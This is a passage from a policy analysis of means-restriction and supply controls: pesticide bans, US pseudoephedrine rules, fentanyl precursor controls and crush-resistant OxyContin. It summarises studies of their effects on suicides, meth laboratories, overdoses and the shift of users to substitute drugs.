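Manuweera and colleagues compared Sri Lanka's yields of cereals, pulses and root crops from 1980 to 2005 with those of India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. They also examined 13 vegetable crops and the cost of growing rice. Yields varied from year to year, but no more than in the neighbouring countries, and they did not drop after the 1995 and 1998 bans. Rice became more expensive to grow around 2002, when fuel prices rose and the currency weakened. Knipe and colleagues likewise found that rice yields increased over the period that included the second round of bans.

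These comparisons would not detect a small loss in yield, and the pesticide registrar's office, which administered the bans, took part in the study. The result also depended on planning. The Ministry of Agriculture coordinated the bans, and for each crop and pest, farmers could still buy another affordable product that worked about as well. Manuweera and colleagues warn that moving farmers to newer, less toxic types of insecticide might raise prices significantly.

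### Bans in other countries

Rubbo and colleagues reviewed nine studies published since 2017, all from Asia, and found that pesticide suicides fell after every ban. The effect on total suicides varied much more.

| Place and year of bans | Pesticide suicides | All suicides | Comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka, 2008–11 | −50% | −21% | 2015 with 2011 | Knipe and colleagues |
| South Korea, 2012 | −49% | −13% | 2013 with 2011 | Lim and colleagues |
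| China, 2008–16 | −60% | −45% | 2018 with 2006 | Rubbo and colleagues |
| Taiwan, 2018–20 | −44% | −7% | 2020 with earlier trend | Rubbo and colleagues |
| Kerala (India), 2005 and 2011 | −48% | +3% | 2015 with before the bans | Rubbo and colleagues |

Much of the variation probably comes from how common pesticide suicide was before the bans. In Taiwan it accounted for about 12 per cent of suicides, so a 44 per cent cut in pesticide suicides could lower the total by only about 5 per cent, close to the measured 7 per cent. China's figures include the effects of rapid urbanisation. In its most urban areas, pesticide suicide was already falling and did not fall faster after the bans. In less urban areas it had been rising, and the bans reversed the trend.

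Taiwan had banned 36 other pesticide formulations in the 1980s and 1990s but left on sale the weedkiller it banned in 2018. Pesticide suicides fell by two-thirds between 1987 and 2010, but the total suicide rate was higher in 2010 than in 1987. Rubbo and colleagues conclude that bans prevent suicides only when they cover the products that people are dying from.

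## Cold medicine and other drug precursors

A precursor is a chemical used to make another substance, such as an illegal drug. Many precursors also have ordinary uses. Pseudoephedrine, a decongestant in cold and allergy medicines, is the main ingredient of the methamphetamine made in small home laboratories in the United States. Methamphetamine is a highly addictive stimulant, and making it causes fires and burns and leaves toxic waste. Since 1988, American governments have tried to keep pseudoephedrine from home producers while leaving it available to people with colds.

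Precursor rules apply at different points in the supply chain. Controls on bulk suppliers bind the companies that make, import or distribute the chemical. Counter rules require pharmacies to limit how much each customer buys, check identification and keep a log. Prescription-only rules forbid pharmacies to sell the medicine without a doctor's approval. All three restrict access, but controls on bulk suppliers need only a few companies to comply, while counter rules need tens of thousands of pharmacies to do so.

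Displacement is also likely to be a bigger problem here than with pesticides, because addiction does not pass the way a suicidal crisis can, and dealers have a strong incentive to find another source.

### Two suppliers closed in 1995

Congress regulated bulk powder in 1988 but left tablets alone. In 1993 it restricted ephedrine tablets, which contain a close substitute for pseudoephedrine, and gave the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) more oversight of suppliers. Laws in 1996 and 2000 tightened the limits on large sales but exempted blister packs, the foil-backed sheets in which shops sell most cold tablets. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, recount that producers responded to each law by switching to whatever source it had left unregulated. By the early 2000s they were using ordinary cold medicine.

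The most effective single action came in mid-1995, when the DEA closed two suppliers that had provided more than half of the precursors used in American methamphetamine. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that after the closures the price rose from about $30 to $100 a gram and purity fell from 90 to under 20 per cent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, admissions for drug treatment by 35 per cent, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55 per cent.

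The effect soon wore off. The price returned to its old level within four months, while purity, admissions and arrests came close to theirs within eighteen. Suppose hospital admissions halved at once and then recovered in a straight line over those eighteen months. The action would then have prevented as many admissions as normally occur in four and a half months:

0.5 × 18 ÷ 2 = 4.5

Closing two companies produced a large but temporary gain. Dobkin and Nicosia also found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

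The study compares one market with itself over time, so it cannot rule out other causes. The price tripled just after the closures, which is unlikely to be a coincidence, but the slow recovery is harder to interpret because many other things could have changed over eighteen months. In a passage quoted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *The War on Drugs* (2009), Dobkin and Nicosia credit the success to a highly concentrated supply of precursors, and warn that it may be hard to repeat with drugs whose supply is less centralised. Making pseudoephedrine and ephedrine takes a complex industrial process, so there are few factories to watch, whereas cold tablets containing them are sold in thousands of shops.

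### Limits and logbooks at the pharmacy counter

Oklahoma introduced the first state counter rule in 2004, and 34 other states followed by 2006. A federal law set similar rules nationwide that year. It limits each customer to 3.6 grams of pseudoephedrine a day and 9 grams a month, and requires shops to keep the product out of customers' reach, check identification and record every sale.

Because the states acted at different times, Dobkin and colleagues could compare states that already had a rule with states that did not yet have one. For each state and month, they estimated an equation of this form:

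laboratories found = β × R + state + month

R is 0 before the rule and 1 after it, and β measures the rule's effect. The other terms account for lasting differences between states and for changes that affected the whole country in a given month. The monthly adjustment is needed because laboratory numbers had begun to fall before most states acted, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the rules' effect.

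The rules reduced the number of laboratories that police found by 36 per cent, or about 5 per state per month from an average of 13.9. The number of medium-capacity laboratories fell most, by 54 per cent. The number of the largest fell by 22 per cent, which could be due to chance. Dobkin and colleagues weighted each laboratory by how much it could make and estimated that capacity within a state fell by 26 per cent. Police probably found a larger share of laboratories once they could read the sales logs, so the true fall may have been greater.

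But the drug did not become scarcer. Estimates of the price change ranged from a fall of $1.83 to a rise of $2.89 a gram, against an average price of $49, and purity rose slightly if it changed at all. Positive drug tests at work and in hospitals did not fall detectably, and neither did arrests for possession or sale.

The evidence on use is weaker than the evidence on laboratories. The workplace tests ended in April 2006, which left less than a year of data for states that acted late. A urine test also shows whether someone has taken the drug in the past few days, but not how much. Dobkin and colleagues calculate that halving a dose would shorten the detection period, normally three to five days, by only 9 to 12 hours, so the tests could have missed a drop in use among people who cut down without quitting. The unchanged price is better evidence that supply did not fall, because a shortage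 should have raised it, as one did in 1995.

A simple estimate helps to explain the result. The DEA estimated that domestic laboratories other than the very largest supplied about 35 per cent of the methamphetamine Americans used in 2004. If the rules cut that production by 26 per cent, the fall in national supply was about 9 per cent even with no displacement:

0.35 × 0.26 = 0.09

Importers could make up a loss of that size fairly easily, and the DEA reported that imports from Mexico rose at about that time. *Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?* (2014), the version of the study published in the *Journal of Public Economics*, adds that producers bought ingredients in neighbouring states without such a rule but did not systematically move their laboratories there. Dobkin and colleagues infer that production moved abroad.

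### Group buying and electronic tracking

The fall in laboratories did not last either. *Drug Control* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, shows that reports of laboratories, dump sites and equipment fell from more than 24,000 in 2004 to about 7,000 in 2007, then rose to more than 15,000 in 2010. Law enforcement officials attributed the rise to a simpler way of making small batches and to smurfing, in which many people each buy the legal limit of cold medicine and pass it to one producer.

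Smurfing gets around a purchase limit because each buyer stays within it. It is also profitable, since a box that costs $7 or less can resell for $30 to $100. Officials told GAO that organisers had recruited homeless people, students and elderly people as buyers.

Many states responded by replacing paper logs with a shared database that refuses a sale when the customer has reached the limit. Pseudoephedrine manufacturers pay for the main system. In 2011 it covered eleven states and refused about 435,000 purchases while allowing 15.5 million. GAO nevertheless found that laboratory incidents kept rising in the three states that had used electronic tracking longest:

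| | Tracking began | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | 2008 | 622 | 310 | 1,359 |
| Oklahoma | 2006 | 914 | 114 | 880 |
| Tennessee | 2006 | 2,369 | 603 | 2,153 |
| United States | | over 24,000 | about 7,000 | over 15,000 |

Meth lab incidents roughly doubled nationally between 2007 and 2010 but rose about 3.5- to 8-fold in the states that adopted tracking. GAO's comparison makes a large benefit from tracking unlikely. It doesn't show that tracking made matters worse, because it is purely descriptive and a state with a growing problem has more reason to adopt tracking.

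By blocking excessive purchases, the database also made its own sales log less useful to police. A log lets police trace people who buy too much, but once the software refuses those sales, nobody in the log has bought too much, and the most suspicious customers look like everyone else. Police in Indiana and Tennessee told GAO that investigations slowed after their states switched to a system that blocks sales. False identification made the log even less useful. One Tennessee group of at least eight people used more than 70 false identities over nine months, and the database stopped only one of their purchases.

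### Prescription-only sale in Oregon and Mississippi

Oregon made pseudoephedrine prescription-only in July 2006, and Mississippi did so in July 2010. Oregon's rule is hard to evaluate because the federal behind-the-counter rule took effect the same year. Mississippi's legislature passed its law abruptly in February 2010, partly to avoid lobbying by drug companies, so researchers have a clear date to work with.

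Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (2014), in *Are Prescription-only Precursor Control Laws a Prescription to Lower the Social Costs*, compared Mississippi with a "synthetic" Mississippi, a weighted mixture of other places that resembled it before the law. Kentucky and Tennessee made up about three-quarters of the mixture and the District of Columbia most of the rest. In the two years after the law passed, police found 1,209 small laboratories in Mississippi, 65 per cent fewer than the 3,500 in the synthetic one. To test whether chance could produce such a gap, the researchers repeated the calculation as if each of the other states had passed the law instead. None showed a fall as large as Mississippi's.

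Cunningham and colleagues found no effect of Mississippi's law on the price of methamphetamine. Price was their only indicator of supply to users, because the state had no usable data on drug treatment or hospital tests. They conclude that the law stopped small local producers, who made only a small part of the methamphetamine used in the state.

The 65 per cent estimate may be too high. Laboratory incidents were climbing steeply in Kentucky and Tennessee, whereas GAO reports that they fell by more than half between 2009 and 2011 in Mississippi's other neighbours, which had no prescription rule for most of that period. Groups of buyers from Mississippi also began using pharmacies in Tennessee, Alabama and Louisiana. If some of that medicine supplied laboratories in Tennessee, the law raised the incident count used to judge its effect. The DEA also ran out of money for cleaning up laboratories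 from February to October 2011, which gave police less reason to report them. Even so, the law probably had some effect, since Mississippi's decline began within months of it and was larger than any of its neighbours'.

Using a statistical model to adjust for other factors, GAO attributed a fall of more than 90 per cent in Oregon to the prescription rule, though two earlier academic studies had not found a significant fall. Incidents in Oregon had already dropped by 63 per cent in the year before the rule, and they fell by 76 to 94 per cent from 2005 to 2011 in neighbouring states without one. The Missouri evidence is somewhat more persuasive. Between 2010 and 2011 incidents rose by nearly 7 per cent statewide but fell by almost half in the south-eastern corner, where most of the towns with prescription rules are.

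Buyers also crossed state lines. Pharmacies in neighbouring states recorded more than 172,000 purchases by people with Mississippi identification, though some of these people just had colds. Whenever Oregon police could trace medicine found in a meth laboratory, it had come from another state. Arkansas and Alabama later required people from Mississippi to have a prescription for pseudoephedrine, as Mississippi itself did.

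Oregon and Mississippi have since repealed the rule, and from January 2022 pharmacists there could again sell pseudoephedrine without a prescription. If the rule was keeping laboratories away, they should have returned after the repeal. But a low number of laboratories after 2022 would not show that the rule had been useless between 2006 and 2021, because cheap imports give users less reason to make methamphetamine themselves. GAO's figures end in 2011 and the Mississippi study in 2012, so neither shows how much of the benefit depended on keeping the rule.

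### The burden on people with colds

Mississippi's law placed a noticeable burden on lawful users. Pharmacies in the state sold or dispensed about 749,000 packs of medicine containing pseudoephedrine in 2009 and 191,000 in 2011, a fall of about three-quarters. (The figures exclude Walmart's over-the-counter sales.) Over 2010 and 2011 together, they sold about 827,000 fewer packs than they would have at the 2009 rate. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the law prevented 2,291 laboratories, which works out to about 360 fewer packs sold for each laboratory prevented.

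Some of those packs would have gone to laboratories, and the sales figures can't separate them from packs that would have treated a cold. Sales of phenylephrine, the replacement decongestant in many products, did not rise. GAO suggested that many of the lost sales might never have been for colds, or that people with colds might have gone without or used other remedies, but it did not choose between these explanations.

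Phenylephrine was probably a poor replacement for pseudoephedrine. GAO relied on a 2007 Food and Drug Administration (FDA) committee, which had judged the usual dose effective. In 2023 another FDA committee concluded that the drug does not relieve congestion when swallowed at that dose. People who switched to it because pseudoephedrine now required a prescription therefore lost more than GAO assumed.

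The prescription requirement seems to have caused less trouble than the industry predicted. Patients could often get a prescription by telephone, doctors' associations in both states reported little extra work, and the state pharmacy boards heard few complaints. But nobody had surveyed patients, and those without a regular doctor or insurance probably had more trouble getting a prescription.

The benefit was small relative to methamphetamine use as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite national costs for 2005 of $29 million for cleaning up laboratories and $32 million for injuries and deaths in them, together less than 0.3 per cent of the $23 billion cost of all harm from the drug. But these figures leave out much of the harm to families and neighbours. Tennessee alone removed 1,625 children from homes with laboratories between 2007 and 2011, at a cost of about $70 million in foster care.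 In Mississippi, the number of children whom officials classed as endangered by drugs fell by 81 per cent in the rule's first year, according to the state's narcotics bureau. There is a reasonable case for the rule as a way to reduce explosions and the number of children in contaminated homes, but almost no case for it as a way to reduce addiction.

The counter rule burdens each customer less, but it applies to far more people. In 2011, the database covered eleven states and allowed about 36 purchases for every one it refused. Every customer had to show identification and have their name stored in a system that police can search online, and some of those refused must have had ordinary colds.

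### Imported methamphetamine

By 2010 Mexican groups supplied about 80 per cent of the methamphetamine that Americans used, so American pharmacies had little influence over the market. Mexico's controls could reach much more of it. The DEA (2021) credits cooperation with Mexico for a 19 per cent fall in purity and a 56 per cent rise in the price of a pure gram between 2007 and 2008. The agency was judging its own success, and the figures have no comparison group. Still, a price change that large is what one would expect if controls reached the main source, and neither the counter rules nor Mississippi's law produced one.

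American home laboratories multiplied again after 2007, and Cunningham and colleagues treat Mexico's restrictions, which had made imports scarcer, as a likely cause. Production therefore shifted across the border in both directions, depending on which country had just tightened its rules. Producers can also make a weaker form of the drug without pseudoephedrine, and a rule on that one chemical cannot stop them.

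Precursor rules can also change who runs the trade. Small producers had long dominated the methamphetamine market in the Czech Republic. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found that organised crime and foreign nationals became more involved after the country restricted precursors, and that non-fatal poisonings did not clearly fall.

Current prices and purity are hard to establish because the government publishes little systematic data on drug markets. Midgette and Reuter (2024) urged it to restore researchers' access to the DEA database that studies in the 1990s and 2000s relied on. Figures on deaths are more recent. SHADAC's *U.S. Overdose Death Rate Dropped Nearly 30% in Two Years* reports that methamphetamine and cocaine account for a growing share of American overdose deaths. That growing share does not mean more stimulant deaths, because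 the national rate fell by almost 30 per cent between 2022 and 2024, mainly because fentanyl killed fewer people. *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses* (Midgette and Reuter, 2026) found that deaths from stimulants without fentanyl stayed flat. Two decades of rules on pseudoephedrine have evidently not made methamphetamine a minor problem.

### Fentanyl and Chinese precursor controls

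Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid so strong that a small error in dose can kill. China banned its production in 2018. Dasgupta (2026) explains in *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* that the ban gave Mexican groups an opening to produce the drug closer to American customers. They still bought many of the ingredients from Chinese suppliers.

American deaths from all drug overdoses peaked at about 112,000 in the year to August 2023 and fell 40 per cent to about 67,000 in the year to April 2026. In January 2026 *Science* published an explanation based on precursors. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Vangelov et al., 2026) argues that a major disruption, possibly tied to action by the Chinese government, made fentanyl scarcer from mid- or late 2023 and sharply reduced deaths. If this is right, a control on suppliers has saved far more lives than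 any pseudoephedrine rule.

Much of their evidence comes from drugs that American police seized. *What's behind the stunning decline in American opioid deaths?*, a newspaper article by two of the researchers, Caulkins and Reuter, summarises it. The purity of fentanyl powder had risen for several years and then fell in the second half of 2023, and counterfeit pills began to contain less of the drug. Seizures also fell, from 29,000 kilograms in 2023 to 23,000 in 2024, according to DEA figures reported by EMS1, a news site for ambulance crews. Smaller seizures could just mean less police work, but Caulkins and Reuter point out that federal enforcement remained intense.

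Users' own accounts are consistent with this. *Has there been an interruption in fentanyl supply?*, a separate analysis of Reddit, found the word "drought" in 18 of 13,682 threads (0.13 per cent) on a fentanyl forum between January 2020 and June 2023. Between July 2023 and October 2024 the word appeared in 143 of 3,993 threads (3.6 per cent), about 27 times the earlier share.

Canada is a useful comparison because its criminal groups also buy precursors from China. Deaths there fell at around the same time as in the United States, although Canada has usually put more emphasis on public health (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Because the two countries have different drug policies but a common source of chemicals, a supply shock is a more likely explanation for both declines than domestic policy. But both countries also went through the pandemic, so the comparison can't rule out other common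 causes.

The connection to China is the least certain part of the argument. Fortune (2026) reports that little is known about what Chinese officials actually did in 2023, and describes the paper as "a bit speculative". The DEA's 2025 annual threat assessment offers some support. According to the Washington Examiner's *Reduced fentanyl supply likely contributed to drop in US overdoses*, the DEA saw signs that Mexican cartels were struggling to obtain some key chemicals, and believed that some Chinese suppliers had become wary of selling them abroad. This is consistent with the paper's explanation, but disputes within the cartels or pressure on smugglers could also cause a shortage of precursors.

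### Objections to the supply-shock explanation

Timing is probably the most serious difficulty. Dasgupta reports that eight states reached their highest death rates in 2020, 17 more in 2021 and another 20 before mid-2023, so a shock in mid-2023 cannot have started the decline in most of the country. It could have made an existing decline much steeper, which would fit Dasgupta's finding that deaths fell fastest in every region during 2024. The national figures are compatible with a supply shock as one large cause, but not as the only one.

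He also told The Philadelphia Inquirer that users' protective behaviour influences how the drug supply affects the number of deaths. He cites an estimate that up to 49 per cent of the increase in overdose deaths in 2020 came from COVID-19 and the accompanying restrictions, so some of the later fall may be a return to normal. Homicides are also on course to fall 46 per cent below their 2022 peak, which Chinese precursor controls can hardly explain.

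Kastalia, the deputy editor of a drug policy magazine, raises a different objection in Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction*. Weaker fentanyl does not necessarily mean less of it for sale, because dealers may sell as many bags as before with less of the drug in each. This matters for measuring the size of the market but less for deaths, since a weaker bag is safer however many are sold. Kastalia also notes that people who post on Reddit do not represent fentanyl users in general. Vangelov and colleagues accept this, but it is a smaller problem because the argument depends on when reports of a shortage began to increase rather than on how many users reported one.

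Other explanations for the fall in deaths also have weaknesses. Midgette and Reuter judge that wider distribution of naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, and easier prescribing of addiction treatment are each too small to explain it. They could not assess whether fentanyl had already killed so many of the people most at risk that fewer remained to die. Reuter, who also co-wrote the *Science* paper, told EMS1 that demand does not seem to have dropped, because prices have not gone down. An unchanged price for a weaker product means a higher price per dose, as one would expect from a shortage.

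Fentanyl deaths have been falling for almost three years, which is puzzling given that in 1995 the market recovered its price in four months and most other measures in eighteen. The Partnership to End Addiction, an American charity, notes that the researchers cannot explain why traffickers have not found new ingredients or turned to suppliers in other countries, such as India. In *The Overdose Decline and the Limits of Single-Cause Explanations* (2026), Jeffrey Singer of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the paper excellent but thinks it gives Chinese controls too much credit and the adaptability of drug markets too little. Midgette and Reuter (2024) write that many chemicals can substitute for one another in making synthetic drugs, so a lasting shortage would be harder to achieve than with pseudoephedrine. Reuter and his colleagues suggest that the decline may have begun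 to slow because producers have found other sources.

Past disruptions have also had costs that don't show up in death counts. Kastalia mentions medetomidine, a sedative that dealers now mix with fentanyl and that makes overdoses harder to treat. Reuter says a heroin shortage in Australia around 2000 had substantial benefits even though methamphetamine use rose afterward. Whether a new drug cancels the benefit of restricting the old one depends on how dangerous the new one is, as with the pesticides that Sri Lankan farmers switched to.

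The alternative to controlling suppliers is mostly arresting dealers and users. The United States spent about $9.8 billion on drug enforcement in 2010, compared with $3.7 billion on treatment. Axios' *China's fentanyl crackdown led to a stunning drop in U.S. overdoses* (2026) reports that Vangelov and colleagues see little evidence that tougher policing, at street or wholesale level, makes drugs more expensive or harder to get. They find their result encouraging because controlling precursors does not require mass arrests. Neither their paper nor the pseudoephedrine studies compare the two approaches directly, so the case for supplier controls rests mainly on the contrast between the tripling of prices in 1995 and the mixed results of ordinary enforcement.

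A control on foreign suppliers also depends on a foreign government. American officials can inspect a pharmacy in Mississippi, but they have to negotiate with China over a chemical company there. The Drug Policy Alliance (2026), which campaigns against punitive drug laws, warns that tension with the United States could make China less willing to enforce its rules, after which precursor sales might resume.

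## Crush-resistant OxyContin

American regulators had much more power over OxyContin than over the ingredients of fentanyl, because one American company, Purdue Pharma, made every legal tablet. OxyContin is a prescription painkiller containing oxycodone, an opioid similar to morphine. Each tablet releases the drug slowly over twelve hours, so it holds a large dose of 10 to 80 milligrams, compared with 2.5 to 10 in Percocet, another oxycodone painkiller.

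When the FDA approved OxyContin in 1995, it expected the slow release to discourage misuse. But anyone who crushed a tablet got the whole dose at once, and could snort or inject it. The FDA estimated that the number of people who admitted using OxyContin non-medically rose from about 400,000 in 1999 to 2.8 million in 2003, according to Brillient Corporation's *External Review of FDA Regulation of Opioid Analgesics* (2023), which the agency commissioned.

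In August 2010 Purdue stopped shipping the original tablet and replaced it with one that is hard to crush and forms a thick gel in water. The price did not change, and patients who swallowed the tablet as directed got the same pain relief.

### A company's decision that became a rule

Purdue made the change voluntarily, but it still worked as an artifact-level control because the protection was in the tablet and applied to every user regardless of intent. Regulation followed in April 2013, when the FDA (2013) determined that the original formulation had left the market for safety reasons and refused to accept applications for generic copies of it. In August the FDA withdrew its approval of the original formulation at Purdue's request, having concluded that the drug's benefits "no longer outweigh its risks".

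The new tablet is a block, and the ban on the old one is a removal. Without the ban, the new tablet would have achieved little, because other companies could have sold crushable copies. The ban presumably also suited Purdue, which no longer had to compete with cheap versions of its own product.

The crush-resistant tablet spread much faster than car immobilisers did. The original formulation made up only 7.4 per cent of OxyContin prescriptions by January 2011 and 0.6 per cent by that December. But the new tablet does nothing to stop people from swallowing too many, which is the most common form of misuse according to the Los Angeles Times' *Revamped OxyContin hasn't curbed abuse and overdoses, experts say* (2020). Some users also found ways to defeat it, though these took time and effort.

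### Heroin deaths in the states with most misuse

In a national survey, the share of people who reported misusing OxyContin fell by about 40 per cent between 2010 and 2014. Over the same period the heroin death rate more than tripled, from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. The two trends could have separate causes, since states were also tightening their rules on painkillers.

To isolate the tablet's effect, Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, used the fact that OxyContin misuse had been far more common in some states than in others. Between 2004 and 2009 it ranged from 0.26 per cent of people aged 12 and over in Illinois to 1.15 per cent in Rhode Island. The new tablet should therefore have changed more in Rhode Island than in Illinois. For each state and year, they estimated an equation of this form:

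heroin death rate = δ × M + state + year

M is the state's rate of misuse before 2010, and δ measures how strongly that rate predicts heroin deaths in each year. The state and year terms serve the same purpose as the state and month terms in the study of pharmacy counter rules. If the new tablet pushed people towards heroin, δ should be near zero until 2010 and rise afterwards.

That is what happened. Before 2010, states with a lot of OxyContin misuse had no more heroin deaths than other states, and the trends were the same too. By 2013, each extra percentage point of earlier misuse went with a fall in misuse that was 0.8 points larger and with 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Dividing one by the other gives the number of heroin deaths for each percentage point by which the new tablet cut misuse:

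2.5 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 3.1 per 100,000

The national heroin death rate rose by 101 per cent between 2010 and 2013. Alpert and colleagues also estimate that it would have risen by only 21 per cent without the new tablet, which would therefore account for as much as 80 per cent of the increase. This figure is less certain than the state comparison because it depends on predicting heroin deaths in a hypothetical state with no OxyContin misuse.

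Other explanations fit the pattern poorly. General painkiller misuse did not predict the rise in heroin deaths once the researchers controlled for OxyContin misuse, and cocaine deaths showed no similar pattern. Excluding Florida, where authorities were closing clinics that sold opioids freely, hardly changed the result.

Alpert and colleagues found no net change in overdose deaths from all drugs in the first three years after the tablet changed. Their estimates leaned towards an increase, but the margin of error was wide. Painkiller deaths had already been rising faster in the states with most misuse, so it is difficult to say how many the new tablet prevented.

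### The month the trends changed

Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, inferred the effect of the reformulation from the timing of changes in national trends. They used a statistical test on monthly and quarterly data to find the most likely date of each change between 2009 and 2011. Oxycodone prescriptions stopped rising in August 2010, the month Purdue switched to crush-resistant tablets, and heroin deaths began to rise steeply in September. None of the seven other opioids that the DEA tracks showed a significant downward break at that time, so a general turn against opioids is an unlikely cause.

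To find where the change did most harm, they divided the states into four groups, according to whether oxycodone shipments and heroin deaths had been above or below the median before 2010. Heroin deaths followed similar trends in all four groups until the change. Afterwards, deaths rose most in the states that had been above the median on both measures, where the monthly death rate was on course to double in about a year and a half.

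Florida's crackdown on clinics probably also contributed, but later. In states whose residents had often travelled to Florida for opioids, the trend changed most clearly in October 2011, when Florida's full set of reforms took effect. Evans and colleagues calculate that the crackdown could explain at most a quarter of the rise in heroin deaths in those states from the tablet change to the end of 2014.

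Evans and colleagues found no detectable change in the national trend of heroin and painkiller deaths combined. They conclude that each prevented painkiller death was replaced by a heroin death. Their result is consistent with that conclusion, but also with a modest net rise or fall in deaths.

### Why a few switchers were enough

Most people who misused painkillers never took up heroin. The deaths could cancel out anyway, because heroin is more dangerous. Evans and colleagues estimate that about 0.15 per cent of people who use painkillers recreationally die of an opioid overdose in a given year, compared with 0.5 per cent of heroin users. The share of people who would have to switch for deaths to stay the same is therefore

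0.15 ÷ 0.5 = 0.30

If three in ten people who gave up painkillers moved to heroin, the expected number of deaths would not fall. Both teams cite a small survey of OxyContin users in drug treatment. A third said they had replaced OxyContin with another drug, and 70 per cent of those had chosen heroin. That is about 23 per cent of everyone surveyed, not far below the break-even point of 30 per cent. Only 3 per cent said they had stopped misusing drugs.

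The comparison is rough. People who crushed their tablets probably ran a higher risk than the average recreational user, so getting them to stop would have saved more lives than the calculation assumes. New heroin users may also be at greater risk than experienced ones, in which case switching would have caused more deaths than it assumes. Still, the comparison explains how the new tablet could reduce the number of people misusing opioids, as Evans and colleagues think it probably did, without reducing the number who died. Displacement in the formula has to be measured in deaths, not people, and a dangerous substitute can raise it to 1 or more.

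Heroin had also become cheaper and easier to get. According to DEA figures that Evans and colleagues use, a pure gram cost over $3,000 in 1981 and under $500 by 2012, in 2012 dollars. Mexican suppliers had spread from the big cities to suburbs and small towns, where customers could order by phone and meet a driver. Unlike a person in a brief suicidal crisis, someone dependent on oxycodone felt the need for it again within a day, and by 2010 they could often buy heroin cheaply instead.

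Comparing the four groups of states helps test how much access to heroin mattered. In states with high oxycodone use but little heroin, combined deaths from heroin and painkillers grew more slowly after the change. In states with plenty of both, combined deaths grew slightly faster, and the difference between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance. The contrast is less clear when the analysis includes the years from 2013, when dealers began mixing fentanyl into heroin. The evidence supports the narrow lesson that making a pill harder to crush can succeed and still fail to reduce harm when dependent users can easily get a substitute that is at least as dangerous. Evans and colleagues warn against concluding that every crush-resistant drug will fail.

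### Preventing new cases, and the deaths that came later

Defenders of the new tablet can argue that a three-year study mostly measures its effect on existing users. Many people who become dependent on opioids start by swallowing pills, move on to snorting or injecting them as their tolerance grows, and only then turn to heroin. A crush-resistant tablet could interrupt that progression, so its benefit would appear slowly, as fewer people became dependent. Alpert and colleagues accept this possibility and think such tablets may do more good in countries where opioid misuse is only beginning.

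Evans and colleagues estimated that, allowing for the 17 per cent fall in recreational painkiller use between 2010 and 2014, the reformulation would prevent about 120 heroin and painkiller deaths a year in the long run. Heroin alone killed more than 10,000 Americans in 2014. The researchers add that fentanyl would reduce this benefit, which could take a decade or more to arrive because people who die of heroin overdoses do so, on average, five to ten years after they start using the drug.

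Later evidence suggests that the reformulation increased harm. Powell and Pacula revisited the differences between states in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*. *The Enduring Impacts of OxyContin Reformulation*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that total overdose rates rose in places where OxyContin misuse had been common. Between 2009 and 2017, overdose deaths grew by 27 per 100,000 people in the ten worst-affected states and by less than one in the ten least affected. The new tablet may not account for all of that gap, because the states also differed in other ways. But even if it prevented many new cases of dependence, by 2017 that benefit had not outweighed the deaths among people who had moved to illegal drugs.

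Some dispute the link with heroin. Brillient Corporation notes that FDA researchers found no evidence that the change increased heroin use or dependence. Others point out that heroin use began to rise before 2010, which is true but does not explain why deaths accelerated abruptly that autumn.

### The FDA's verdict in 2020

In 2014 Purdue asked the FDA to let it advertise the new tablet's benefits on the label. It withdrew the request the following June, after receiving the briefing material that FDA staff had prepared for a public meeting. In 2016 the agency ordered Purdue to study whether the tablet had reduced misuse and its consequences, and in September 2020 it put the results to a panel of outside advisers. They voted on whether the evidence showed that the new tablet had meaningfully reduced three things:

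| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by snorting, injecting or other non-oral routes | 20 | 7 |
| All misuse of OxyContin | 2 | 26 |
| Opioid overdoses | 1 | 26 |

The advisers who voted against were judging the evidence, not concluding that the tablet had no effect. Lewis Nelson of Rutgers University, a panel member, called the evidence "fairly poor". Many overdoses involve several drugs, so it is hard to say what one tablet contributed. The panel agreed that some people had probably switched to heroin and other opioids, but thought causation would be hard to prove.

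Purdue pointed out that overdoses had fallen among patients whose only opioid prescription was OxyContin. FDA staff accepted this but replied that few patients used OxyContin without other opioids, according to Bloomberg News' *Reformulated OxyContin's benefit against abuse remains unclear a decade later* (2020). The agency's reviewers concluded that it was unclear whether the new tablet had reduced overdoses or benefited public health overall, according to the consumer newsletter *Worst Pills, Best Pills*.

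The advisers also worried about the label "abuse-deterrent". Some doctors took it to mean that the tablet was less addictive, but it is no less addictive when swallowed. If crush resistance makes prescribers less careful, it could create some of the dependence it is supposed to prevent.

### Checking the patient's record

States also tried to control who received opioids. Most set up prescription drug monitoring programmes, databases that show doctors and pharmacists what other opioids a patient has obtained. Some required prescribers to check them first. Such a law resembles a gate because the duty falls on the doctor, but it regulates use in the sense that it screens the patient and does not change the tablet.

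Studies of these programmes disagree. Evans and colleagues cite one that found fewer opioid overdose deaths and others that found little or no effect on prescribing. Research on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans, suggests that laws requiring doctors to check the databases reduced opioid misuse, while databases that doctors could ignore had little effect.

The programmes do not seem to have caused or prevented the rise in heroin deaths, which followed almost the same path in states that had a database before 2010 and in states that adopted one later. That comparison does not separate out the laws that made checking the database compulsory, so it provides little evidence about the strongest programmes. When Alpert and colleagues accounted for compulsory checks separately, their estimate of the tablet's effect on heroin deaths barely changed.

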